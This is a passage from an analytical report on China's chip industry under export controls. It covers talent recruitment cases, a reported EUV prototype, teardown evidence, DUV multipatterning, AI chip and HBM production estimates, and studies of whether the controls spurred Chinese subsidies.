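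The typical conviction is for an administrative offence, which is much easier to prove than trade secret theft because a company either has a permit or doesn't. Prosecutors in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, bring charges in roughly 70 percent of their unlicensed-business cases but only about 20 percent of their trade secret cases. If the 20 percent rate applied across Taiwan, the 67 theft investigations would have led to about 13 prosecutions.

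In one case of hidden recruitment that Edwards describes, a chip designer joined Blue Ocean Smart System in 2020 for $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He understood it to be an American company, but everyone else in the weekly meetings where he handed over his code and designs was in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and alleged that Blue Ocean was a front for a Nanjing company with an almost identical name. The engineer appears to have given his employer only work that it paid for, so China may have gained a chip design without anyone stealing a secret from TSMC.

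Other companies used foreign registrations. The bureau says SMIC, for example, set itself up in Taiwan as a Samoan company. Hui He, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues that Chinese companies were hiring by market principles, as Western companies do in China. Taiwan's law leaves Chinese chip designers few legal ways to hire there, so hiding their ownership doesn't by itself show that they planned to steal anything.

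Some of these cases involve state money. Focus Taiwan's *9 Chinese firms busted for illegally poaching Taiwanese high-tech talent* (2023) reports that many of the nine companies had investment from a state fund, the national academy or a chip conglomerate. In 2024, prosecutors alleged that the chip company Hestia Power used money from a Big Fund sub-fund to open its Taiwanese operation through shell companies (Taipei Times, 2024). They also accused Naura, which denied any poaching. These investments do not show that officials chose whom to hire.

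Penalties for unlicensed recruitment seem too small to deter a well-funded company. In a case over Goke's unapproved Taiwanese subsidiary, a court gave four people sentences of four to six months, suspended for two years, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The bureau named Goke again in August 2026. Taiwan has raised the maximum fine for unauthorised Chinese investment from NT$600,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), but some of Beijing's signing bonuses for a single engineer start at $700,000.

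The cases about theft itself are few and recent. In April 2026 a court convicted former TSMC engineers of taking secrets. TVBS News called the case a test of Taiwan's 2022 law. It involved the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, rather than a Chinese recruiter. In July, prosecutors charged another former TSMC employee with stealing core technology and attempting to leak it to China, according to AFP's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026).

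A raid or a conviction for running an unlicensed office shows that a company hired people, but not whether they improved a Chinese product. A count of these cases also leaves out engineers who moved to China lawfully, such as Liang, who went to SMIC.

### Samsung's memory technology and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors have made the clearest allegation of a successful transfer. In December 2025 they indicted ten people, including former Samsung employees, over DRAM technology that allegedly reached CXMT. Prosecutors said one researcher had copied hundreds of process steps by hand before leaving, and that CXMT used the material to develop a process it put into mass production in 2023. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) developing the original technology. A company's computer monitoring would not detect handwritten notes, and customs officers are unlikely to look for them.

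The indictment does not establish guilt, but it followed a conviction on related facts. In February 2025 a Seoul court gave a seven-year prison sentence to a former Samsung manager who had joined CXMT.

CXMT also had lawful sources of technology. It says it built on millions of documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and it was already producing DRAM in 2019. Stolen process steps could have saved it much testing, but it would still have needed to adapt them to its own machines. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that state funds and Taiwanese recruits together helped Chinese memory and display makers overtake their Taiwanese rivals. That is plausible, though cheap capital alone could explain much of the change.

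### The Dutch cases

Girardi and Horan rate the overall risk of Chinese interference in the Dutch chip industry as "very high", based on their judgement of how likely interference is and how much damage it would do. The rating also covers hacking and pressure over raw materials, so it doesn't measure recruitment alone. In one of their main examples, which involved no recruitment, hackers stole chip designs from the Dutch company NXP between 2017 and 2020.

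Former ASML employees founded XTAL in California in 2014. ASML accused the company of using stolen software code and won an $845 million judgment. Girardi and Horan treat the case as an example of Beijing inducing employees to steal. ASML's chief executive at the time rejected that explanation and blamed a handful of the company's own staff in Silicon Valley. According to court documents cited by Reuters, the engineer at the centre of the case filed for bankruptcy and now works in Beijing with government support. The state may therefore have rewarded a theft that it did not order. Because of the bankruptcy, the size of the award also mattered little, as it would against a shell company with no assets to seize.

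The Hague Centre study recommends stricter vetting of staff at sensitive sites. The standard Dutch background check does not cover what applicants did outside the Netherlands or the EU. Employers also cannot legally screen people solely because of their ethnicity, which Dutch labour law treats as discrimination. European privacy law limits what ASML can find out about employees after they leave.

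### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

The most important reported result of recruitment is a prototype EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed it early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's products. The machine was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip.

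ASML's machines produce this light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors that each take months to make then focus the light. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus, whereas the Chinese prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. The team made it larger to increase its power, after failing to match ASML's dimensions. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers have struggled to get optics like those Zeiss makes. The institute in Changchun reportedly found a way to feed the light into the prototype's optical system, though the optics still need a lot of work.

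The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties to protect. One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Two current ASML employees said that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Another recruit, Lin Nan, had led ASML's work on light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

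The project also needed hardware, so the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype contained restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed. Better policing of second-hand parts could slow this work even though the engineers are beyond the reach of export law. The later allegation that a complete ASML EUV machine had reached China remains unproven.

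Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its reporting on the prototype, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. Patents, job advertisements and auction listings support parts of the account, but they can't confirm how well the machine works. The sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

The government aimed for the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. As of late 2026, it has apparently not made a working chip, but a project this secret might not announce one. In July 2026, Girardi and Horan still described ASML as the only producer of EUV machines and said China's attempts to copy its technology had had limited success. The lithography progress reported that year concerned DUV machines such as Aishengna's.

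### How many years recruits can save

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001. Seven years later, in 2008, AMD and IBM announced a working test chip with one layer printed by an early ASML EUV machine. China's target of making chips three to five years after its own prototype would save two to four years at this stage. If China's prototype makes chips in 2028, it will have taken three years, but this isn't comparable to the 18 years between ASML's prototype and 2019, when factories first sold chips made with its machines.

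ASML took 11 years to get from that test chip to commercial production, mostly because the light source was too weak to process wafers at a profitable speed. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if its light source is powerful, reliable and clean enough. He considers this technically feasible, partly because China can copy a machine that already works. If recruited engineers helped China do it in half the time ASML took, commercial production would begin in the mid-2030s. It could begin earlier if the state paid factories to use machines that are too slow to be profitable.

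An engineer who left ASML in 2020 knows the machines it made then, and ASML has since begun selling a more precise generation. China could therefore copy the older machines successfully and still be a decade behind. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 5 nm-class process, a type TSMC introduced in 2020, so even an old EUV design could allow China's foundries to produce far better AI processors than they can make without EUV.

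Edwards reports that experts put China 3 to 10 years behind TSMC. If the speed of AI chips keeps doubling every 1.4 to 1.7 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre products, a 3-year delay would make China's chips about 4 times slower than the leading ones, and a 10-year delay would make them 60 to 140 times slower. Much of that growth in speed comes from better design and simpler number formats, which China can adopt without new machines, so the gap due to manufacturing would be smaller. Even so, shortening the delay by a few years could make a large difference.

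Hui He thinks poaching has slowed over the past three to five years, partly because of stricter rules in the United States and Taiwan and partly because China now has more chip engineers of its own. The graduates in Shenzhen are part of that domestic supply. Stricter hiring laws could keep new knowledge from leaving ASML or TSMC, but would do little about what earlier recruits have already taught colleagues in China.

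## Chip teardowns and production estimates

Teardowns of finished chips are the best public evidence of what Chinese factories can make, which recruitment records can't show. Analysts can buy a Huawei phone, take out the processor and measure its circuits. This tells them little about how many chips the factories produce or at what cost, so they have to estimate those figures from factory capacity, sales and memory supplies.

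### What opening a chip reveals

An engineer photographs the bare die, then cuts thin slices from it and examines them with an electron microscope. The most useful measurement is the pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. Each process has its own combination of pitches, so a match can identify the foundry and the node. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that SMIC had published no roadmap identifying its newest nodes, which makes physical measurements especially valuable.

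Markings can also identify the memory. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, opened several of Huawei's latest phones for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some contained Samsung memory of a type that has shipped in volume since 2022, and others contained CXMT memory packaged in the 45th week of 2025. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, but the markings don't show whether it got Samsung's memory under a licence, through a distributor or in some other way.

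A chip's cross-section doesn't show which machine printed a line. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish layers that needed two rounds of patterning from those that needed four, but they couldn't determine the wavelength of the light. The conclusion that SMIC works without EUV therefore also depends on ASML's statement that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Phones contain only chips that passed their tests, so a teardown can't show how many failed. Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* estimates the manufacturing cost of one Huawei processor by "reverse costing", which works backwards from the measured chip using assumptions about the factory. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges" in SMIC's newest process, inferring them from the tight spacing of the wires.

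### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023 without giving details of its processor. Within days, TechInsights found that SMIC had made the chip, the Kirin 9000s, with a 7 nm process, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). The process was SMIC's second 7 nm generation, known as N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes it as the most advanced process without EUV that TechInsights had found in commercial use.

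SemiAnalysis had reported shipments of an earlier SMIC 7 nm chip in 2022. Huawei's flagship phone was evidence that SMIC was producing 7 nm chips in volume, because Huawei could hardly have sold the phone across China with only a few working dies.

TechInsights measured the die at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC made for Huawei in 2020. TSMC used its denser 5 nm process for the Kirin 9000, so Huawei had to design the new chip with fewer transistors.

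Manners (2024) reports in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* that Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said the chip showed that the controls were working because it was "years behind" American ones. That is fair for 5 nm and below, but the October 2022 rules were supposed to restrict production at 14 or 16 nm, and SMIC was well beyond that. The phone isn't evidence of a breach, because SMIC had reached 7 nm before those rules existed, and Tom's Hardware attributes SMIC's later progress to equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

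SMIC has since advanced one more generation. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the new process in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a TSMC process with about 224 million, according to a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

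Transistor density doesn't measure a chip's performance. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the processors in three-year-old flagship Android phones. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work on one standard test using 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from SMIC's process.

### How DUV can do the work of EUV

Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. A foundry can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart in one DUV exposure. The tightest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, which an EUV machine could print in a single exposure.

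A foundry without EUV can split the pattern between two masks, the plates that carry the design. It prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. The two exposures have to line up almost perfectly. If the lines and gaps are all meant to be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 15 and 25 nm, and neighbouring wires may touch.

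For its finest layers, SMIC appears to use a method that avoids some of these alignment errors:

1. The foundry prints temporary lines 130 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film and etches most of it away, leaving film only on the sides of each line.
3. It removes the temporary lines. The remaining walls of film are 65 nm apart, because each line has left two.
4. It coats those walls and repeats the process, which leaves lines 32.5 nm apart.

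This produces long, unbroken lines, so the foundry needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. The extra films, etches and cuts take machine time, and any of them can spoil a chip. If each extra step ruined 0.5 percent of chips, 50 extra steps would ruin 22 percent.

TSMC's N6 process does not need quadruple patterning for its wiring. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process to use quadruple patterning on more layers to reach roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. They think each step looks feasible, but the difficulties accumulate.

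Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar TSMC nodes, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers who change an early step therefore wait longer to learn whether the finished chip is better.

A company can still make advanced chips on older equipment if it can afford the inefficiency. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that one of ASML's older DUV machines can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably better ones, if low speed and poor yields can be "ignored or subsidized".

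### From wafers to processors

To estimate output, an analyst multiplies wafers per month by dies per wafer and by yield (the share of dies that are good), then divides by the number of dies in each processor. Yield depends heavily on die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area.

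In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18 percent for one of 665. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve the yield.

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If it used 10,000 of them for the Ascend 950, and each standard wafer held about 140 dies, a 35 percent yield would give 490,000 good dies a month. At two dies per processor, that is enough for 245,000 processors a month, or 2.9 million a year. If a fifth of those failed during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, about 2.4 million would be left.

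The table shows a range of yields, before packaging losses. Its illustrative assumptions are that SMIC spends $10,000 on each wafer and that Huawei pays $200 for each good die.

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Processors per year | Foundry's yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 14 | 0.8 million | –$864 million |
| 20 percent | 28 | 1.7 million | –$528 million |
| 35 percent | 49 | 2.9 million | –$24 million |
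| 60 percent | 84 | 5.0 million | +$816 million |

At 20 percent, a commercial foundry would switch those wafers to phone chips. Patel and colleagues say SMIC had given Ascend dies only a small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. But a government could cover the $528 million loss by spending about 1 percent of the capital in the Big Fund's third phase each year.

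Huawei might not need the subsidy. At a 20 percent yield, the two dies in a processor use about $714 worth of wafer processing. Epoch AI assumes the better version of the Ascend 950 sells for around $20,000, so Huawei could pay for all the failed dies and still make money. Machine time limits production more than cost does, as in the earlier example of low-yield production.

### How many AI chips China makes

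Published production estimates differ by a factor of four for the same year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, includes some of the lowest and also makes its own projections. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, published by Gulf News, attributes Huawei's internal target for 2026 to unnamed people.

| Source | Year | Number | What it counts |
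|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000 | Chinese AI chips |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Chinese AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend processors, including those with TSMC dies |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Ascend dies, including stock |
| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million on aggressive assumptions | Huawei AI chips |
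| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend processors |

The Commerce Department's figure may exclude processors that contain TSMC's dies, which would reduce its apparent conflict with the other estimates. Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 processors with two dies each, so it is about half of Epoch AI's estimate rather than slightly above it.

McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But in the firm's September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues give 805,000 for that year and about 300,000 for 2026. McGuire may have confused the two years or used a different report.

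Chip counts understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. It estimates that Nvidia's chips would have the combined peak speed of 23 million Nvidia H100s, and Huawei's that of 880,000, less than 4 percent as much. The estimate most favourable to Huawei in Epoch AI's range is 6 percent.

McGuire reaches a similar result. On the aggressive assumptions, Huawei's computing output falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The two analyses are separate, but both draw on the companies' published specifications and on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different data.

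Huawei's share falls because Nvidia's chips are improving too. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei would have to double its total computing output about every 17 months to keep pace with Nvidia, even if Nvidia's unit sales did not grow.

Huawei's chips probably compare less well with Nvidia's in practice than their peak speeds suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not finish a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. But Huawei can connect more chips than Nvidia in one high-speed system, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip.

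It is also useful to compare Huawei's output with chip smuggling, since Chinese companies can't buy most of what Nvidia makes. If about 100,000 restricted chips reached China each year in 2024 and 2025, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are several times what smugglers brought in. Domestic substitutes now probably give China more computing power than smuggled chips do, though many of these substitutes contain foreign parts.

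### Stockpiled dies and memory

The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo supplied much of Huawei's early production. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, higher than the CSIS figure given earlier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that about 3 million dies provide as much computing power as 1 million H100s. Huawei therefore gained more computing power from a single failure to check a customer than Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 output.

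The TSMC dies also make SMIC's progress harder to judge. Teardowns have found phone processors made by SMIC, but teardowns of the 910B and 910C found dies made by TSMC. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of those AI processors. Patel and colleagues disagree, and expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs in 2025. The Ascend 950 should be a better test of SMIC's progress, because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC.

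Chinese companies also collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in December 2024, after BIS announced the HBM controls but before companies had to comply. The December stacks alone are enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. Better enforcement could not have stopped those sales, because they were legal until the deadline.

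Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still relies on this memory.

| Processor | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

A third of these Huawei processors use foreign HBM. They supply more than a third of the computing power because the 910C has a higher peak speed than the 950. Each 950 provides about half the computing power of an H100, so the 950s account for about 540,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs for the other 340,000. Including the 950s with smuggled memory, about 43 percent of Huawei's computing output depends on foreign HBM. The HBM stockpile should run out in 2026.

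### High-bandwidth memory

If SMIC can make dies for more than 2 million processors a year, a shortage of memory probably explains why Huawei finishes fewer. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest this. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins several memory dies, drills thousands of tiny vertical connections through them and bonds them into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If 96 percent of layers are good, 72 percent of eight-layer stacks work, but if 85 percent are good, only 27 percent work. These layer rates are hypothetical, but the resulting stack yields are close to reported ones. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters' sources, puts yields at about 70 percent at SK Hynix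 and 20 to 30 percent at CXMT.

CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's H200, by the end of 2026. It had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation and that the memory would probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

CXMT has enough money and ordinary memory capacity. The Big Fund's third phase invested $2 billion in it, according to Patel and colleagues. In the second quarter of 2026, it had about 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had practically all the HBM revenue. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, which BIS did not do. Subsidies and legal purchases have therefore given CXMT most of what it needs except high yields,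 which take practice.

It is unclear how much HBM China already makes. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was producing it in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026. Without those processors, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

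Huawei has partly avoided the HBM shortage by changing its processor design. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the supply of domestic HBM would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 processors in 2026. Their forecast was close to Epoch AI's figure for processors with Chinese HBM, but they did not expect Huawei to make so many with slower memory. The slower memory in the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR suits processing a user's prompt, the first stage of answering a request. Generating the answer needs faster memory because the processor must repeatedly fetch the model's stored numbers.

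Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this because the memory in a purported picture of the chip sits too far from the processor dies. A proper teardown could settle the question.

Prices are further evidence of a shortage. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026, as memory costs rose. Chinese companies have also bought HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. Two distributors allegedly got some of this memory into China attached to chips that did not work. Patel and colleagues believe this scheme has stopped.

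Better enforcement may now make the most difference for HBM. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would still produce only 11 percent as much as Nvidia, but about 11 times what it could make with Chinese HBM alone. Smuggling much less HBM could still double Huawei's output.

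### Domestic market shares

Chinese companies sold 1.65 million of the 4 million AI processors delivered in China in 2025, or 41 percent, and Nvidia had 55 percent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. TrendForce forecasts a domestic share of 50 percent for 2026.

These shares count processors by brand, so a Huawei processor with a Taiwanese die and Korean memory is "domestic", and a weak processor counts the same as a strong one. Domestic designers also compete for the same supplies. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it needs SMIC wafers and HBM that Huawei also wants. Cambricon's recent sales missed expectations as supply tightened.

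CSIS reports that the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment was 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened, then rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Purchasing mandates account for some of that increase. CSIS thinks the increase probably came mostly from tools for older chips. American toolmakers' sales to China often kept growing, but more slowly than if Chinese factories had not been replacing their products.

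Individual steps differ widely from the average. In etching and deposition, Chinese firms supply about 40 percent of the market. Naura reportedly makes 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. Quadruple patterning relies heavily on etching and deposition, so it shifts some of the difficulty from lithography to the steps where Chinese suppliers are strongest. That helps SMIC only if these suppliers' tools are precise enough for 7 nm production.

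According to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), TrendForce also sees good progress in cleaning and polishing but does not list inspection among the steps where domestic tools have spread furthest. Weak inspection tools would make poor yields harder to fix, because engineers have to find a defect before they can remove its cause.

TrendForce considers lithography the main bottleneck, and Electronics360 reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to quadruple patterning. Aishengna's first immersion DUV machines still need testing, and the Shenzhen EUV prototype has apparently not made a working chip. Funding has let SMIC buy more of ASML's older machines but has not yet produced a Chinese replacement for them.

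### Spreading and stacking

The state can also spread what SMIC has learned. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government is making SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a rival foundry group. A private company would rarely help a competitor in this way. If Hua Hong can use the processes, restrictions on SMIC alone will stop fewer chips, and BIS will have more factories to watch.

Huawei hopes to overcome the limits of lithography by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It introduced a partial version in a 2026 phone processor and reports 54 percent more transistors in the same area. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits in 2028.

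US controls do not cover many of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch leader in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Some of the equipment sold to China may be for other products.

Yield is again the problem, because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks would work if the dies were the size of a phone chip, but about 1 percent would work if the dies were 800 square millimetres, before any losses in bonding. Testing each die before bonding would avoid much of that waste, but Huawei would still need many more wafers for every finished processor.

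## Statistical and historical studies of cause and effect

China makes more and better chips than it did when the United States began restricting its chip industry, and the Chinese state spends more on them. The controls may have caused some of that spending, and the spending may have weakened the controls. But both governments were responding to the same rivalry, so controls and subsidies could have risen together even if neither affected the other. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

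The recent controls can't have caused the 2006 chip plan or the Big Fund, because both came years earlier. The controls could still have made the fund's third phase larger or steered it towards toolmakers.

Trends that began before the controls can also look like effects of them. Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). Spending grew by 19 percent a year between 2015 and 2018 and by about 12 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, so the 2019 listing may not explain the increase.

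BIS is also more likely to put companies with larger subsidies on the Entity List, as Hayakawa and Yang found among companies that trade on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. A comparison of restricted companies with the rest would therefore show more state money at the restricted ones, even if being put on the Entity List had not increased their subsidies.

### A difference-in-differences example

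Researchers usually deal with this by using a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much restricted firms changed and subtracts the change at similar firms that BIS did not restrict. The invented numbers below are average research spending per firm, in millions of yuan.

| | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted firms | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Similar unrestricted firms | 80 | 115 | +35 |
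| Estimated effect of the restriction | | | +15 |

The restricted firms spent more from the start, but this does not bias the estimate because the method compares changes in spending. Spending rose by 50 million yuan at the restricted firms and by 35 million at firms that BIS did not restrict, so only the 15 million difference counts as an effect of the restrictions.

The estimate is correct only if spending in both groups would have grown by the same amount without the restriction. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether spending in the two groups grew by similar amounts in earlier years. If spending at the restricted firms had already been growing by 3 million yuan a year more than at the others, that trend would account for 12 million of the 15 million yuan.

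The restriction must also leave the comparison firms unaffected. Suppose the listings frightened every Chinese firm into spending an extra 20 million yuan on research in case it was next. Both rows would include that 20 million, so it would cancel out, and the researcher would still report 15 million when the true effect on the restricted firms was 35 million.

The effects of China-wide controls are especially hard to measure because, since October 2022, these controls have affected the whole advanced chip industry, leaving no obvious comparison group of unaffected Chinese chipmakers. Most of the careful studies therefore examine the Entity List or an older rule, and their results may not apply to the controls that matter most for AI.

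### Counting restrictions and subsidies

Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors governments' trade measures, has compared the controls and subsidies directly. Martín Espejo (2026), in *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block*, counted the restrictions that the United States and its partners imposed on China between 2017 and May 2026, along with China's subsidies to the same industries. The partners are members of Pax Silica, a technology coalition that the United States formed at the end of 2025. Both counts rose, and each marked tightening came before a visible increase in Chinese support. Martín Espejo says that the chart of these counts does not prove that one caused the other.

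The parallel rise is weak evidence even of a close link, because the chart shows cumulative counts, which can only go up. Any two things that governments did often after 2017 would produce a similar chart. The counts also give a small city grant the same weight as a national fund.

The timing is doubtful too, because the database records only the year of many measures and dates them to 1 January. Washington announced major chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A Chinese subsidy recorded only by year would be dated to the January after one of these announcements, whichever month Beijing approved it.

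The United States, Japan and South Korea also expanded their chip subsidies in these years, though nobody had cut them off from advanced chips. Rivalry and worries about supply were evidently enough to prompt subsidies.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied software projects each week on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the five weeks before and after four American policy announcements. Weekly copies of AI language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the researchers associated with China, compared with 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

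The researchers inferred the country of GitHub activity from the time of day. If they used GitHub's default timestamps, which are in UTC, the hours they counted as Chinese also include the European and Indian working day and much of the American morning. One of the export control announcements came on 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. People worldwide rushed to try it, so some of the increase may have had little to do with export controls.

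### Subsidies and research at restricted companies

Hayakawa and Yang offer better evidence that the controls caused more state support. They studied 15,653 yearly observations of manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022. They matched each restricted company with an unrestricted one that had similar productivity, equipment, ownership and past subsidies. Subsidies to the restricted companies rose by about 23 percent relative to their matches in the year BIS listed them.

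The increase went mainly to companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Companies with case-by-case review built up their inventories instead. This makes sense because companies that can't get licences to stockpile need another kind of help.

The increase lasted a year, but the study could follow companies for only one year after that. It also measured only the subsidies that companies recorded in their accounts, so it missed state share purchases, the largest form of support in Ebrahimi's figures for toolmakers. The full response could therefore be much bigger than 23 percent, or Beijing could have paid for some of the grants by cutting other support.

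Studies disagree on whether restricted companies did more research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* that the Entity List raised research intensity, or research spending relative to a company's size, by 16.58 percent the following year. They attribute part of the increase to government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending, and suspect that earlier studies mistook a decline in companies' size for an increase in inventiveness.

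If a company spends 100 million yuan on research and has assets of 2 billion, its research intensity is 5 percent. If its assets fall by 6 percent, as Hayakawa and Yang estimated in their main comparison, its research intensity rises to 5.3 percent without any extra research. That is a proportional increase of 6.4 percent, well short of 16.58 percent. The fall in assets also disappeared when they used another statistical method. Falling assets can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

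Hu and colleagues also found an increase in research spending, though Hayakawa and Yang object that the study did not correct for how BIS picks its targets. The extra subsidies seem better established than the extra research. Neither study would normally include Huawei, the most important restricted company, because it is not listed on a stock exchange.

### Why the patent studies disagree

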